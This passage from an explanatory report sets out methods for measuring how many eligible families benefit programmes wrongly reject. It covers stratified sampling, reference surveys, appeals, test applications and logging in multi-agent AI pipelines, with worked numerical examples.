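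That is probably a minimum, since other eligible people may not have called even when they could choose the time. The experiment doesn't identify which families in the ordinary group lost out, but it does measure how much harm a single step causes. An agency could test a document check or a chatbot the same way, by randomly giving some applicants another way to complete that step.

### Why suspicious cases can't give an error rate

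Auditors usually find more mistakes per hour if they choose cases that look doubtful. Suppose 1,000 of the rejected families in the example had scores close to the cut-off, and 300 of them were eligible. The remaining 600 eligible families were among the other 7,000 rejected. The table shows what auditors would expect to find with different ways of choosing 400 families to check, and what they would conclude if they treated each sample as random.

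| Families checked | Eligible families found | Estimate for all 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 45 | 900 |
| 400 close to the cut-off | 120 | 2,400 |
| 200 close to the cut-off and 200 others | 77 | 1,540 |

Auditors can correct the last estimate because they know the size of each group. They would find that 30 percent of the families near the cut-off and about 8.6 percent of the others were eligible, for a correct total of 900. They cannot correct the estimate based only on families near the cut-off, because nobody checked any of the other 7,000.

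The mixed sample finds 77 families that the agency owes benefits, compared with 45 in the random sample, but its estimate is slightly less precise, with a range of about 620 to 1,180. An agency that wants to compensate people as well as measure its errors may reasonably prefer the mixed sample. To use it, the agency has to choose families randomly within each group and record each family's chance of selection.

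An earlier Michigan system, the unemployment agency's fraud-detection software MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. Blake reports that when the state reviewed 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud decisions, it found no fraud in 93 percent of them. Because the review covered only people MiDAS had flagged, it couldn't measure how much fraud the software missed. That would require checking a random sample of the people it cleared.

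Selective audits also make poor training data. If a state trains a risk model only on cases that an older model chose, the training data will contain little about errors in other cases, and the new model may keep selecting the same kinds of households for audit. The SNAP risk model avoided this problem because it was trained on randomly selected recipients, but its data included no rejected applicants.

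### Finding people who never applied

A sample of applications leaves out families that never applied. If another 300 eligible families had not heard of the programme in the example or had given up before filing, the programme would have missed 1,200 of 2,300 eligible families, and the exclusion error would be 52 percent instead of 45.

A reference survey can find these families because it starts with a list of households instead of a list of applications. The Mandiri Institute found that about a third of Indonesia's poorest households received no social assistance, a figure that includes people who never registered. In the Indonesian experiment, the survey took place before selection began, so the outcome could not influence what people told the interviewers.

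Such a survey could use a simple random sample of 2,000 households. About 400 would be from the poorest fifth, enough to measure exclusion error to within about 5 percentage points. By Aiken and colleagues' figures, a new consumption survey costs less than a twentieth as much as a new round of registry interviews, so measuring the errors every few years is much cheaper than registering everyone again.

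On its own, the survey can't tell an agency what to fix. Interviewers should also ask whether each household applied, collect the facts that the eligibility rule uses and, with permission, match the household to the agency's records. Each poor household without aid then belongs in one of these rows:

| What happened to the household | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| It never applied | Outreach or a difficult application |
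| It applied and met the rules, but the agency rejected it | A false denial |
| It applied and the rules excluded it | The design of the rules |
| It qualified but the programme had no place for it | The budget |

Simpler surveys can provide some of this information. Urban Institute's *Paperwork Burdens Cost One in Eight Working-Age SNAP Recipients Their Benefits* (2025) used a national survey to find people who lost benefits because of paperwork in 2024. The survey can reach households whose certification expired, which the federal sample of negative decisions leaves out. But it relies on people's memories and can't establish that all of them were still eligible. It also reveals little about families that never joined SNAP, because it covers people in SNAP households.

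### Appeals and village meetings

Appeals let applicants supply facts the agency didn't have, unless the rules forbid it, as they did in South Africa. They are also the quickest way to help a particular family. But successful appeals are a very incomplete measure of errors. If 30 percent of the 900 wrongly rejected families appealed and 85 percent of those won, the agency would count about 230 successful appeals, which is only about a quarter of the wrong rejections.

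The people who appeal may also differ from those who don't. They received and understood the notice, had time to respond and believed they could win. The 50 CalFresh cases that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested came from appeal hearings, so they were useful for testing software but could not show how often California's notices were wrong. An agency can reduce this problem by re-examining a random sample of people who did not appeal.

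Public meetings let neighbours comment on the whole list, including mistakes that benefit the person selected. But people have to be willing to speak. In Niger, villagers approved almost every proposed household, although every selection method had made many errors.

The private comment boxes in Indonesia also contained few complaints. Under the PMT, there were around 16 mistakes in each neighbourhood, but residents submitted an average of only 1.7 complaints. Under community selection, there were slightly more mistakes, about 18, but complaints fell to 0.6. The number of complaints therefore did not rise and fall with the number of errors measured by consumption. Some of the difference reflects residents' own idea of poverty, so complaints can still be useful evidence that a rule conflicts with local opinion.

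Asking people privately about specific neighbours should produce more information than asking a crowd to approve a list. Auditors could ask randomly chosen residents to name a poor family that the programme missed, then visit that family. This would help find families that never applied, but it would tend to miss those with few acquaintances, whom Niger's single committees also overlooked.

### Rebuilding the model and sending in test cases

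Outsiders can audit a formula without seeing any applications if the agency discloses enough about it. Lighthouse Reports did this in Kenya, where its rebuilt formula rated 39 percent of the poorest 40 percent of households as better off than they were. Such a rebuild covers families who never registered, because the survey it uses includes them. It reveals errors in the formula's design but misses errors in how it was implemented and any adjustments the agency didn't disclose.

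This method doesn't work for an agent that reads whole files, because nobody could reproduce its decisions from a published list of the facts it uses. Outsiders would need the model's version, its instructions, its tools and permission to run it. Even then, a rebuilt agent could give different answers from the original if its outputs vary from run to run.

Testers could instead send invented applications through the agency's own system. They write each case so that the rule allows only one correct decision, then compare the system's decision with it. If they can also see each layer's output, they can trace a planted error through the layers, as Singh and Pawar did with company figures. Pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as the date when a missing income record arrives, can reveal a problem that neither application would show alone.

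Passing a small test proves little about rare errors. If a system decides *n* independent test cases correctly, the highest error rate that remains plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly:

3 ÷ *n*

After 300 correct decisions with no wrong ones, the true error rate for such cases could still be about 1 percent, or 100 wrong decisions in every 10,000. The tests must also resemble real applications. If testers describe every job loss in the language of the regulations, they will not find out what happens to applicants who use their own words. The answer key can also be wrong, as Xiao and Cai's audit of published tests showed.

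### Audits of a pipeline with several agents

An agency that uses several AI agents needs to know where a wrong rejection began. For every case, it should store what each agent received, what it returned, which version of the model and instructions it used, and whether it changed an earlier decision. An agent's written explanation can't replace this record. The agency should also record applications that people abandon, because otherwise those families won't be on the list that auditors sample from.

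Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk. They must record events automatically and allow human oversight, among other requirements. The Act does not require agencies to re-examine a random sample of rejected applicants, so an agency could keep complete logs and still not know how many eligible families it had turned away.

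Auditors can use the logs to trace why each of the 45 eligible families in the sample was wrongly rejected. They might find that 20 were rejected because of a wrong database match, 10 because an agent misread a document and 15 for other reasons. The agency should then fix the database matching first. The exact share is uncertain, since 20 out of 45 is compatible with database matching causing anywhere from about 30 to 59 percent of all wrong rejections.

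A random sample of final decisions can also contain too few cases to assess a layer that rarely intervenes. If a fraud check accounts for 100 of the 8,000 rejections, a random sample of 400 rejections will include about five of them. Auditors should take an extra random sample at each handover, covering both the cases that the layer passed and those it stopped, and weight the results when they calculate an overall error rate. At the handover, they can also compare the figures in a summary with the original document before later agents turn the summary into prose.

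The auditor's own evidence matters most. Suppose the agency has another AI model re-examine the 400 rejected families using the same files, and the second model's errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the original system's, close to the average that Kohli found between models. With the error rates in the earlier examples, the second model would recognise only 51 percent of the eligible families, or about 23 of the 45. Even if it never mistook an ineligible family for an eligible one, the agency would estimate between about 280 and 640 wrong rejections, well below the true number of 900.

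Checking more files would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. The agency would do better to spend the money on evidence the first system never had, such as a phone call to the employer named in a payroll record.
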